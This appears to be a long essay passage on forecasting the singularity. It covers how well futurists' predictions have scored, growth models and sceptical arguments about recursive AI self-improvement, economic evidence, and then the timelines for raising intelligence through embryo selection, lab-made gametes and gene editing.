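Brooks tries to avoid this problem in his own forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he gives each prediction a date in the form "by" or "no earlier than" and marks the results publicly. He also has a category called "not in my lifetime". He defines it as after 31 December 2049, when he would be 95, so the deadline stays fixed however long he lives.

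### Luu's 7%

The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score, 7% correct, after grading the Wikipedia list of predictions that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited in support of the 86%.

Much of the gap between the 7% and 42% scores could come from how graders divide the predictions. Suppose each entry on a list makes three claims, each with an independent 42% chance of being right. A grader who marks every claim separately will report 42%, while one who accepts an entry only if all three claims are right will report about 7% (0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42). The lists were different and real claims are seldom independent, so this example doesn't reconcile the two scores, but it shows how much grading rules alone can change a score.

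Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also make its score too generous. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% on roads even though his only interesting prediction about them was wrong.

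Luu attributes the errors to Kurzweil's habit of assuming exponential growth in nearly every field and rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. At that rate, the average person's remaining life would never run out. Luu puts the actual rise at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for reaching more than a year per year to 2029.

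Kurzweil has kept his dates for AI but changed this one, and his own survival to 2045 depends on this forecast being right. If a wish to live has distorted any of his predictions, it is more likely to have distorted this one than his date for human-level AI.

### Other futurists

Kurzweil's record looks less unusual beside those of others who made long lists of predictions. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that might arrive before 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of them. Open Philanthropy reviewed the list and found that about 45% came true, but warned that many items were ambiguous and that nobody knew how obvious they would have seemed to experts at the time.

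Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that the track record of futurists was fine. He had commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, slightly under half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions had come true, and about a quarter of Heinlein's.

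Luu scored professional futurists much lower, giving the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. The software engineer Steve Yegge, who knew his field in depth, got 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bet against bold claims, got 100%. Luu picked these two from memory as people with good records, so they aren't a fair sample. Caplan's score also shows that a percentage is a poor measure of foresight, because a forecaster can get every prediction right by saying only that nothing surprising will happen.

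A better measure is whether forecasters know how often they are wrong. Kahn and Wiener expected to be right about twice as often as they were. Kurzweil later scored his own predictions more than twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did. Even someone who finds his predictions impressive for their time should therefore be much less confident in his 2029 forecast than he says he is.

Kurzweil's accuracy varied with the kind of prediction. A reader who graded some of his forecasts thought that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Nanotube chips did not arrive, but speech recognition, live captions and translation apps did, several of them closer to 2019 than to the forecast date of 2009. Human-level AI is mainly a software forecast, so his overall score probably understates his chance of being right about it. The late arrival of some software is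 a reason to expect human-level AI after 2029, the year he predicted.

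## Arguments that progress will slow before a singularity

Other sceptics accept that machines may come to design better machines, but expect each improvement to be harder than the last, so that progress slows instead of accelerating. This would explain why a forecast might fail, whereas a forecaster's poor record or personal hopes can only lower confidence in the date.

### One exponent and the date

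A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let I be the intelligence of the best AI systems, measured by how much AI research they can do, and suppose that they do all the research that improves them. Then

dI/dt = c·I^k

The constant c sets the initial speed. The exponent k describes the returns, meaning how the pace of improvement changes as the systems get better.

- If k is below 1, I keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.
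- If k is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same and growth is exponential.
- If k is above 1, the percentage rises, growth is hyperbolic, and I becomes infinite after t = I₀^(1−k)/(c(k−1)), where I₀ is the starting value.

The table uses I₀ = 1 and c = 0.05 a year, so every row starts with growth of 5% a year.

| k | Years until I has grown a thousandfold | Years until I is infinite |
|---|---|---|
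| 0.5 | 1,225 | never |
| 1 | 138 | never |
| 1.1 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 39 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |

Lowering k from 1.5 to 1.1 delays the predicted infinity from 40 years away to 200. Someone aged 30 today could live to see the first date, but even a child born today will not live to see the second. A forecaster who doesn't know k to within a few tenths therefore can't say whether the singularity will come within a lifetime.

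Arguing only against infinite growth also does little to rule out large gains. A thousandfold gain takes 100 years when k is 1.1 and 138 years when k is 1, even though growth reaches infinity after 200 years in the first case and never does in the second. Proving that k is 1 would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but not machines far more intelligent than people. The constant c matters as much as k. If c is ten times higher, every time in the table is ten times shorter.

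### Why real growth never reaches infinity

An exponent fitted to past growth can change when the conditions behind that growth change. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) describes a well-known hyperbolic model from 1960 in which world population reaches infinity in 2026. The model was plausible, since population did grow from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Then people began having fewer children, and the world now has a little over eight billion inhabitants.

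The physical limits that Hutter mentioned also rule out an infinity, because every improvement takes some time, energy and material. But they may apply only late. Suppose that no doubling of I can take less than three months, because the new system needs a training run of that length. In the example with k = 1.5, the first doubling takes almost twelve years, and each later one takes about 30% less time than the one before. The three-month minimum makes no difference until the fortieth year, when I has grown more than four thousandfold.

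### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published a critique of Kurzweil's forecast. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045.

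Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation between neurons they find, so understanding it gets harder as they learn more. In the model, brain science has a k below 1.

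Kurzweil objected that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay. He also repeated his argument that the genome is far too small to specify a separate design for every circuit in the brain, so much of the variation must come from repeated patterns and learning. This argument does not establish when researchers will understand the brain.

Later events made much of the exchange irrelevant. The AI systems of the 2020s learned from text, images and other data, and their makers did not first need a detailed understanding of the brain. The brake may well be real in neuroscience, but most AI research has taken a different approach. Nor did Allen and Greaves claim that the brake would hold forever. *Existential risk from AI* reprints their concession that a singularity of this kind "might one day occur", though they expected it to be very far off.

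### More researchers for the same progress

The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in 2005 that innovation as a whole was already slowing. He counted the important innovations listed in a published history of science and technology, divided the count for each period by world population, and found that the rate per person peaked in 1873. American patents per person peaked in 1915. He concluded that technology was nearing an economic limit and expected the rate of innovation to fall to that of the Dark Ages by 2024.

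That deadline has passed without any such collapse, and in the 2010s Americans began to receive more patents per head than in 1915. Patents are a poor measure of innovation, because their number depends on the law and on how companies use it. A larger problem is that Huebner divided by population. The world's population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so the rate of innovation per person could have fallen by three-quarters without any fall in the total.

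The falling yield per person still matters, and the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured it much better in 2020 by comparing the research effort in a field with the progress it produced. Keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine, and estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every thirteen years. Thorstad adds that a billion dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it, where people catch the easy fish first.

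The chip figures seem to settle the matter for the sceptics, but they don't, as a short calculation shows:

1. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings.
2. An eighteenfold rise in research effort is a little over four doublings.
3. Researchers therefore had to double their effort about once for every five doublings in the chips.
4. If the research effort had stayed fixed, growth would have slowed, with k at about 0.8.
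5. If the chips had done the research themselves, and effort had risen in proportion to their power, k would have been about 1.8.

The same history implies that progress will slow if people do the research but accelerate explosively if machines do. For growth to stay exponential, research effort needs to rise only as fast as the fifth root of computing power. It is uncertain whether research effort would rise that fast, because doubling the number of transistors need not double the amount of good research.

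Chips are also an unusually favourable case. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halves three or four times before efficiency doubles once. Even if research effort doubled whenever efficiency did, it would not offset that decline.

### Naam's squared difficulty

In 2014 the novelist and former software developer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow faster than its intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes his argument at length and then disputes it. Naam pointed out that a dollar buys trillions of times more computing than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest and least accurate methods need effort that grows with the square of the problem's size. If designing a mind of intelligence N also takes effort proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor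 only 70% as intelligent as itself.

The 70% comes from taking the square root of the designer's ability. A designer of ability 2 can build a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of 2. On that scale a designer of ability 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, but the human team in Naam's example, with ability 1, built one of intelligence 2. If we adjust the scale to match the team's result, an AI of intelligence 2 can build one of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than itself. The next two generations reach 3.36 and 3.67, and no later generation exceeds 4.

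Naam's second post starts from this corrected assumption. A reader, Paul Baumbart, calculated that nearly every non-linear level of difficulty produces a series that levels off. These results still support Naam's conclusion that the loop does not run away, but not his claim that it goes into reverse.

The ceiling of 4 also depends on assuming that every generation makes one design effort of fixed length and starts from nothing, whereas real engineers build on earlier work. If the total work needed to reach intelligence I is proportional to I², and the systems work at a rate proportional to I, then I rises by the same amount every year without limit, which is k = 0 in the model. More generally, if the total work is proportional to I^p, then k = 2 − p, so growth runs away only if p is below 1. Neither Naam nor his critics have a measurement of p.

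William Hertling, another novelist, agreed with Naam that no AI would become superhuman overnight. He imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes twelve hours to train and test, one round of improvements lasts 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every eighteen months, the same AI needs about 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. The single AI then becomes a large population of AIs, or one that thinks up to ten thousand times faster, even without a better design. Naam's second post accounts for hardware that an AI designs for itself but leaves out the general improvement of computers over time, so Hertling's point is a good answer to it. His argument depends, however, on computers continuing to get cheaper at that pace for twenty years.

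*Complexity no Bar to AI* also objects to applying the theory of computational complexity to minds at all. The theory's most discouraging results concern exact answers in the worst case, while an intelligent agent usually needs only a good answer to a typical case. Finding the shortest tour through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, but programs have found a tour of 1.9 million cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. This shows that a hard problem need not stop a machine from being useful, but it does not rule out that designing a better mind gets harder each time.

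### Walsh's six arguments

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, that is, by 2046 to 2056. He doubted only that its intelligence would then run away, for six reasons:

1. Vinge's dog would still not play chess if it thought faster, so speed alone does not produce intelligence. This counts against forecasts based only on hardware, such as Moravec's. It has much less force against a system that already does good research, because running that system faster yields more research.
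2. Human intelligence is one point on a spectrum that includes the cockroach and the mouse, and nothing marks it as a tipping point. But people do AI research at present, so the pace could well change when machines become better at it than they are.
3. Ability at a task differs from the ability to improve at it. In 2016 deep learning had done nothing to improve deep learning. This has dated badly: AI systems now contribute meaningfully to AI research, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report.
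4. Returns may diminish. If each generation improves by half as much as the last one did, intelligence never gets beyond double its starting level. This is the same sum as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction, so the ceiling is much higher if the fraction is nine-tenths instead of a half.
5. Intelligence may have limits, both from physics and from the complexity of the thing itself. Walsh grants that nobody has reason to think humans are close to them.
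6. Some problems grow harder faster than any exponential improvement in computers, and some have no general solution at all. He also grants that practical AI relies on shortcuts.

The fourth argument assumes much worse returns than k below 1, because in the growth model intelligence rises without limit even at k = 0. Intelligence reaches a ceiling only if the gains shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. Walsh's evidence is that many AI systems have improved quickly and then stalled, which fits both a ceiling and continued slow growth. Those systems also stalled while people, rather than the systems themselves, were making the improvements.

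### Thorstad's case and the answers to it

Thorstad accepts human-level AI for the sake of argument but disputes that machine intelligence would then keep growing exponentially or hyperbolically until it exceeded human intelligence by about as much as human intelligence exceeds that of mice. He argues that this claim is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence.

Thorstad's most detailed criticism is of Bostrom's later model of an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumes that design effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, and that the difficulty of each improvement falls in proportion to 1/I, which together give k = 2. Bostrom's evidence is that computers had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant,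 as Bloom and colleagues showed, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

The first of these answers is true, but correcting Bostrom's assumption about effort only lowers k from 2 to about 1.8 on the chip figures, which still gives an explosion. The second answer is a much stronger objection. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponentially more computing brought at best linear gains. If research ability also rises by equal steps with each doubling of computing, it adds very little to k, which stays close to 0.8.

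That argument depends on the scale. As Walsh notes, exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the Elo ratings used in chess and Go are already logarithmic. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate has since appeared. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, and it has grown exponentially since 2019. But k depends on how much a system adds to AI research, which none of these scales measures.

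Thorstad also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is a sound reason to doubt that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. But research that ran ten times as fast would fit forty years of progress into four, which most people would still find extraordinary.

In 2022 Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the version published in 2024 he calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker claim. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophers' criticism, concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but maintains that self-improvement could still change AI systems quickly enough to matter for safety. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because Thorstad himself allows that diminishing returns may not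 stop research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He gives no figure for how far that is, and even a modest jump beyond human ability could transform society.

### What economic growth shows

Economic history offers some evidence of acceleration. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 225,000 years in the hunting era, which came before the farming and industrial eras. The change to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the change to industry multiplied that rate by about 60. A third change of similar size would cut today's doubling time of 15 years to between three weeks and three months, which is slightly slower growth than Hanson suggests.

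In the growth model, his eras are periods of exponential growth with k = 1, separated by sudden rises in c. This kind of acceleration does not require the returns to exceed 1. But two changes are a very small sample, and the figure for the hunters rests on rough estimates of ancient populations. The pattern does not show that a third change must happen, or that AI would cause it.

Robert Gordon, an economic historian, expects productivity growth to stay slow rather than accelerate. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calculated that total factor productivity, the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain, rose about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970. He attributed the earlier surge to inventions that could happen only once, such as electric light, running water and the car. He forecast that US output per hour would grow about 1.2% a year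 for the 25 years after 2015. Growth so far has been somewhat faster than that, but far too slow to suggest explosive growth.

Gordon's figures are better evidence than Nordmann's lists, but they too are mainly evidence against accelerating change. People did the research in every period Gordon studied, so the figures are weak evidence about what would happen if machines did it.

In a 2021 paper, the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of an economic singularity. His criterion, similar to Quiggin's elasticity, is how easily computing can replace ordinary labour and capital. If it can do so easily, the fast-improving part of the economy takes over and growth speeds up. Otherwise, the slow-improving parts hold growth back. An approaching singularity should therefore bring faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for the owners of capital, and a growing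 share of computers and software within capital. Most of his tests were negative, including the one on productivity. A few trends moved in the predicted direction, but too slowly to produce a singularity before about the end of the century.

His data end before the recent advances in AI, but newer figures look similar. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

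These results are better evidence about the present economy than about the future. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help a system improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. A feedback loop based on narrow abilities could speed up inside a few companies for some time before it affected national statistics. If it never spread beyond those companies, Nordhaus's tests would stay negative and the singularity would not transform society.

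### Returns to AI research in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also attempt to work out which side of 1 the exponent is on for AI research itself. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and k is above 1 if the product is:

1. The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year.
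2. The gain in research effort is how much more research gets done when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
3. The gain in capability is how many points the index rises when algorithms improve. They estimate about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e, or 2.7.

With these values, the second quantity must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each one-point gain in capability must make research about 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models had made them four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point over the sixteen points of progress since February 2025. The product is then 0.56, so k is below 1. They think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true product even lower.

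However, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list include one of tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the product under both estimates, for productivity gains of two and four times.

| Algorithmic efficiency per year | Researchers twice as productive | Researchers four times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
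| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The last figure is above 1, so changing a single badly measured input can change the conclusion. Correcting the growth rate of research inputs could instead lower the estimate. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than assumed, each unit of effort is producing less than calculated. k was probably still below 1 in 2026, but it could have been above 1. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain from each new point of capability is rising.

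Even a value above 1 might not last. They describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until another part limits overall progress. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI may be good at such optimization but much worse at inventing new architectures. Computing for experiments may be another constraint. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and new ideas are of little use to a laboratory that cannot test them. They cite one attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, and it was inconclusive.

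There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. If so, better algorithms would stop helping once laboratories stopped buying more computers. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have expected to have large computers and so looked for algorithms suited to them. Better AI also brings in revenue that laboratories can spend on more computers, and this second loop could sustain growth when the first is too weak.

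The pace of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs the boost that better AI gives to research against the rising difficulty of further gains, and includes a delay before each gain speeds up the next round. Hertling's 1.4 years of testing is one such delay. A long delay postpones an acceleration but does not cause increasing returns to diminish.

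### Preventing a singularity or delaying it

The objections differ greatly in how much they would rule out if they are correct.

| Obstacle | Consequence if it is real |
|---|---|
| Intelligence has a ceiling close to the human level | no singularity of any kind |
| k stays below 1 even when machines do the research | no runaway, but machines may still pass human ability gradually |
| Computing, data or testing time runs short | growth in spurts, and later dates |
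| The brain is too complex to understand soon | a later date for AI copied from the brain |
| Human researchers find fewer new ideas each | slower progress until machines do much of the research |

Only the first of these obstacles would prevent a singularity under every definition, and it has the least evidence. The evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger, but they apply mainly to progress from human-level AI to far more capable systems, so someone who fully accepts them can still expect human-level AI in the 2030s.

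How much diminishing returns would delay a singularity depends on how much machine intelligence has to grow. Suppose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its current level raised to the power k, starting at 50% a year. With k = 1, it grows tenfold in under 5 years and a thousandfold in about 14. With k = 0.5, returns diminish, and the tenfold gain takes about 9 years. The thousandfold gain takes about 122 years, which is beyond the lifetime of nearly everyone now alive.

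## How long genetic enhancement of intelligence would take

Vinge wrote only one line about the biological route to greater intelligence, and Kurzweil expected genetics to contribute little to it. The timing of this route is still easier to forecast than that of most others, because a large part of the delay is fixed. A child needs about 25 years to grow up and start doing research, however good its genes are. The rest of the delay depends on how much doctors can raise intelligence in one generation, and on whether laboratories can produce several generations without waiting for each to grow up.

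### Polygenic scores and embryo selection

Thousands of common genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence by a tiny amount. Researchers estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of the variants a person carries. According to *What do polygenic scores really predict*, from King's College London, the score gives a person's genetic propensity relative to others in the population, and most studies of such scores compare unrelated people.

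Embryo selection uses the score to choose among embryos from in vitro fertilization (IVF). *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes the usual biopsy, in which a clinic removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo five to seven days after fertilization. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. Clinics already used such biopsies to find single-gene diseases and abnormal chromosomes.

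In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score, but the company predicted only diseases. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 blog post whose author declares conflicts of interest, describes two new companies, Nucleus and Herasight, that also predict IQ.

### The gain from one round

The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score is

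gain = z × σ × r/√2

- z is how far above average, in standard deviations, the best of n random draws from a normal distribution is likely to be.
- σ is the standard deviation of the trait, which is 15 points for IQ.
- r is the correlation between score and trait, so r² is the share of the variance that the score explains.

The √2 is there because embryos from the same two parents differ less than strangers do. Their scores have half the variance of the population's, so their standard deviation is the population's divided by √2.

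With ten embryos, z is about 1.54. If the score explains 10% of the variance, r is 0.316, and the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.316/1.414, or about 5 IQ points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and for a much more predictive score.

| Embryos | z | Gain if r² = 0.10 | Gain if r² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
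| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

More embryos help less and less. Going from ten to a thousand only about doubles the gain, and few couples get even ten.

### Published estimates

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, gave the best-known estimates of the IQ gain from embryo selection. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their table, reports a gain of 11.5 points from choosing among ten embryos, based on a simulation of ten million couples. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the embryos' IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The post calls this conservative because siblings' IQs vary by more than that, but it corresponds to a polygenic score that explains half the variance in IQ (r² = 0.50), several times what any score could explain in 2014. The 11.5 points are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

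Estimates based on real scores are much lower. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues put the top-scoring embryo only about 2.5 IQ points above the average one. According to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay on a genetics blog, their theory held up when they checked it against real large families. The essay also simulates 100,000 families choosing among ten embryos and gets 6 points, assuming that the score explains 14% of the variance, which it treats as the most any such score could explain within families. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average.

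All these figures assume that the best embryo becomes a baby. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern estimated that choosing among ten embryos could add at most 9 points, or about 3 with the best genetic score available in 2016. He then modelled real clinics, where the median patient gets about five embryos. Some embryos don't survive freezing, some fail to implant, and some pregnancies miscarry, so parents often end up with their second or third choice. Using data from two groups of patients, he found that the gain fell from 3 points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other.

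### Accuracy among siblings

The formula assumes that a given difference in genetic score predicts as large a difference in the trait between siblings as between strangers, but for intelligence it predicts a smaller one between siblings. Children from well-off families may have both the variants that raise the score and the advantages of money and schooling, and a score built from data on strangers picks up some of each. Siblings share the same home, so the difference between their scores reflects only the effect of the variants themselves.

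The main scientific dispute about the method is how large this loss is. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence, cognitive abilities*, a study of British twins, tested a score built without data from any of the twins. A score one standard deviation higher went with intelligence 0.30 standard deviations higher among unrelated adults, but only 0.15 higher between non-identical twins. The drop for height was much smaller, about 13% in adults, which suggests that the drop for intelligence has more to do with social differences between families than with a fault in the method.

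Herasight reports a much smaller loss. It tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and got 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.355 within families. The intelligence test had only 13 questions, so chance affects the results a good deal. After correcting for that, Herasight puts the effect on underlying ability at 0.456.

The table converts these results into IQ points for ten embryos. Its last three rows use the formula with the effect among siblings in place of r.

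| Estimate | Who made it | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's table, 2014 | academics | 11.5 |
| Gwern's ceiling | independent writer | 9 |
| Ceiling in *Science fictions* | sceptical geneticist | 6 |
| British twins | academics | 2.4 |
| Herasight, as measured | company that sells the score | 5.8 |
| Herasight, corrected for the short test | the same company | 7.4 |

With five embryos, the corrected figure gives 5.6 points, close to the six that Herasight advertises, so the company's arithmetic is sound. Its correction is also legitimate, but it would raise the twins' figure too, so the fair comparison is between 2.4 and 5.8. Part of that gap is probably real, because the twin study used an older score that explained about half as much variance. Outsiders can't determine whether the rest is real, because Herasight has kept its algorithm secret. The journal that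 published its results allowed this, although one of the three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the algorithm was disclosed. The journal's editors acknowledged that nobody can independently verify how much variance the score predicts. Herasight also built a second score from public data, which lost about as little predictive power among siblings as the first.

A single round of selection therefore adds between 2 and 7 IQ points if the parents have ten embryos and their first choice survives. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following fifty years.

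### Iterated embryo selection

Much larger gains require several rounds. Parents could in principle select in every generation, but each round would then take 25 or 30 years. Iterated embryo selection would compress the generations into months by using embryos as parents. The Singularity Institute explained the idea in 2009 in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and Shulman and Bostrom gave a similar account:

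1. The laboratory collects stem cells from donors, as few as four or as many as several hundred, who between them carry the desired variants.
2. It turns the stem cells into eggs and sperm.
3. It fertilizes the eggs.
4. It reads the DNA of the resulting embryos and keeps those with the highest scores.
5. It takes stem cells from those embryos and goes back to step 2.
6. After the last round, a clinic implants the best embryos.

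The 2009 version requires reading the DNA while the embryo is still a single cell, which would use up its only cell. Shulman and Bostrom avoid this by taking stem cells from embryos that have already grown beyond one cell. They allow up to six months for each set of eggs and sperm to mature, so five rounds would take about two and a half years instead of more than a century.

With the same polygenic score, repeated rounds of selection gain far more than extra embryos do, because each round starts from a higher average. At r² = 0.10, choosing one embryo from a thousand gains 11 IQ points. Five rounds of choosing one from ten would gain about 26 if every round worked as well as the first, but later rounds will gain somewhat less because selection gradually uses up the variation among the donors.

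The children would also be only distantly related to the people who raise them. Gwern guessed that the first such embryos would cost between $1 million and $100 million, far too much to repeat the process for every couple. Shulman and Bostrom expected laboratories to spread the cost over many children. Couples could use their own egg or sperm in the final round but would give up half the gain. A small group of donors would lead to inbreeding, so the laboratory would need either many donors or extra selection against harmful recessive genes.

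### Eggs and sperm from other cells

Step 2 is the one that doesn't yet work in humans. An embryo has no eggs or sperm, so it can become a parent only through in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory. Forecasts for this technique have already proved too optimistic. The 2009 FAQ cites a group of experts who predicted in 2008 that researchers would get human eggs and sperm from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. *Scientists turn stem cells into precursors for sperm, eggs* (2009) reported promising work at Stanford, where researchers turned human embryonic stem cells into precursors that went on to form sperm cells. By the end of 2025, nobody had produced a baby from laboratory-made eggs or sperm.

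Work on lab-grown eggs is much further along in mice than in humans. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan turned mouse skin cells into eggs entirely in the laboratory and obtained healthy, fertile pups. In 2023 his group made eggs from the cells of male mice and produced pups with two fathers, but only 7 of 630 embryos became pups. A success rate of about 1% is impressive in a mouse experiment but too low for clinical use, and iterated selection has to succeed in every round.

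Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto has grown large numbers of early precursors of human eggs and sperm, but not mature eggs or sperm. In September 2025, researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 eggs by moving skin cell nuclei into donated eggs and making each nucleus discard half its chromosomes. About 9% of the fertilized eggs grew for six days, all with abnormal chromosomes. The team expected at least another decade of research before any clinical trial. Each attempt also uses up a donated egg, so even a perfected version wouldn't provide the hundreds of eggs wanted for embryo selection.

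Other researchers are more hopeful. In July 2025 Hayashi thought he was about seven years from producing viable human eggs or sperm. The head of Conception, a Californian company trying to make human eggs, said five years was possible in the best case. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median Metaculus forecast of 2033 for the first birth from a stem-cell-derived egg or sperm. These dates agree with one another, but they come partly from people who need investors, and the experts in 2008 also expected success in five to ten years.

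Legal restrictions would also delay the use of lab-made eggs and sperm. British clinics may use only eggs and sperm that come from human ovaries and testes, so Parliament would have to change the law first. In the United States, a clinical trial would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials in which researchers deliberately make heritable changes to embryos. It is unclear whether that ban would cover lab-made eggs.

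### Editing embryos

Editing would change the embryo's DNA directly, so parents would not need many embryos or lab-made eggs. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for the work. In 2025 several American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, said they would work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. The same year, the main professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Most countries with a policy on such editing prohibit it.

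For intelligence, the larger obstacle is the number of edits. Suppose 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects account for half the variance in IQ. Changing one copy of one variant would then add 0.15 points. A hundred perfect edits would add 15 points, but ten would add only 1.5, less than choosing between two embryos using today's polygenic scores. Gwern points out that each edit risks damaging the cell, that editing did not scale beyond a few changes when he wrote, and that a polygenic score often doesn't identify the right variant to edit. A variant may predict intelligence only because it lies near one that affects it, in which case changing it does nothing. Embryo selection doesn't have this problem because neighbouring variants are usually inherited together.

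### Counting the years

Ordinary embryo selection needs no new technique, so it could start now. The table shows the results if parents select for IQ in every generation from 2027, generations are 30 years apart, and each round gains 5 points. The last column adds the condition that every selected person has children with someone from an unselected family.

| Generation | Born | Starts research at 25 | Total gain, selected partners | Total gain, unselected partners |
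|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2052 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2057 | 2082 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2087 | 2112 | 15 | 8.8 |
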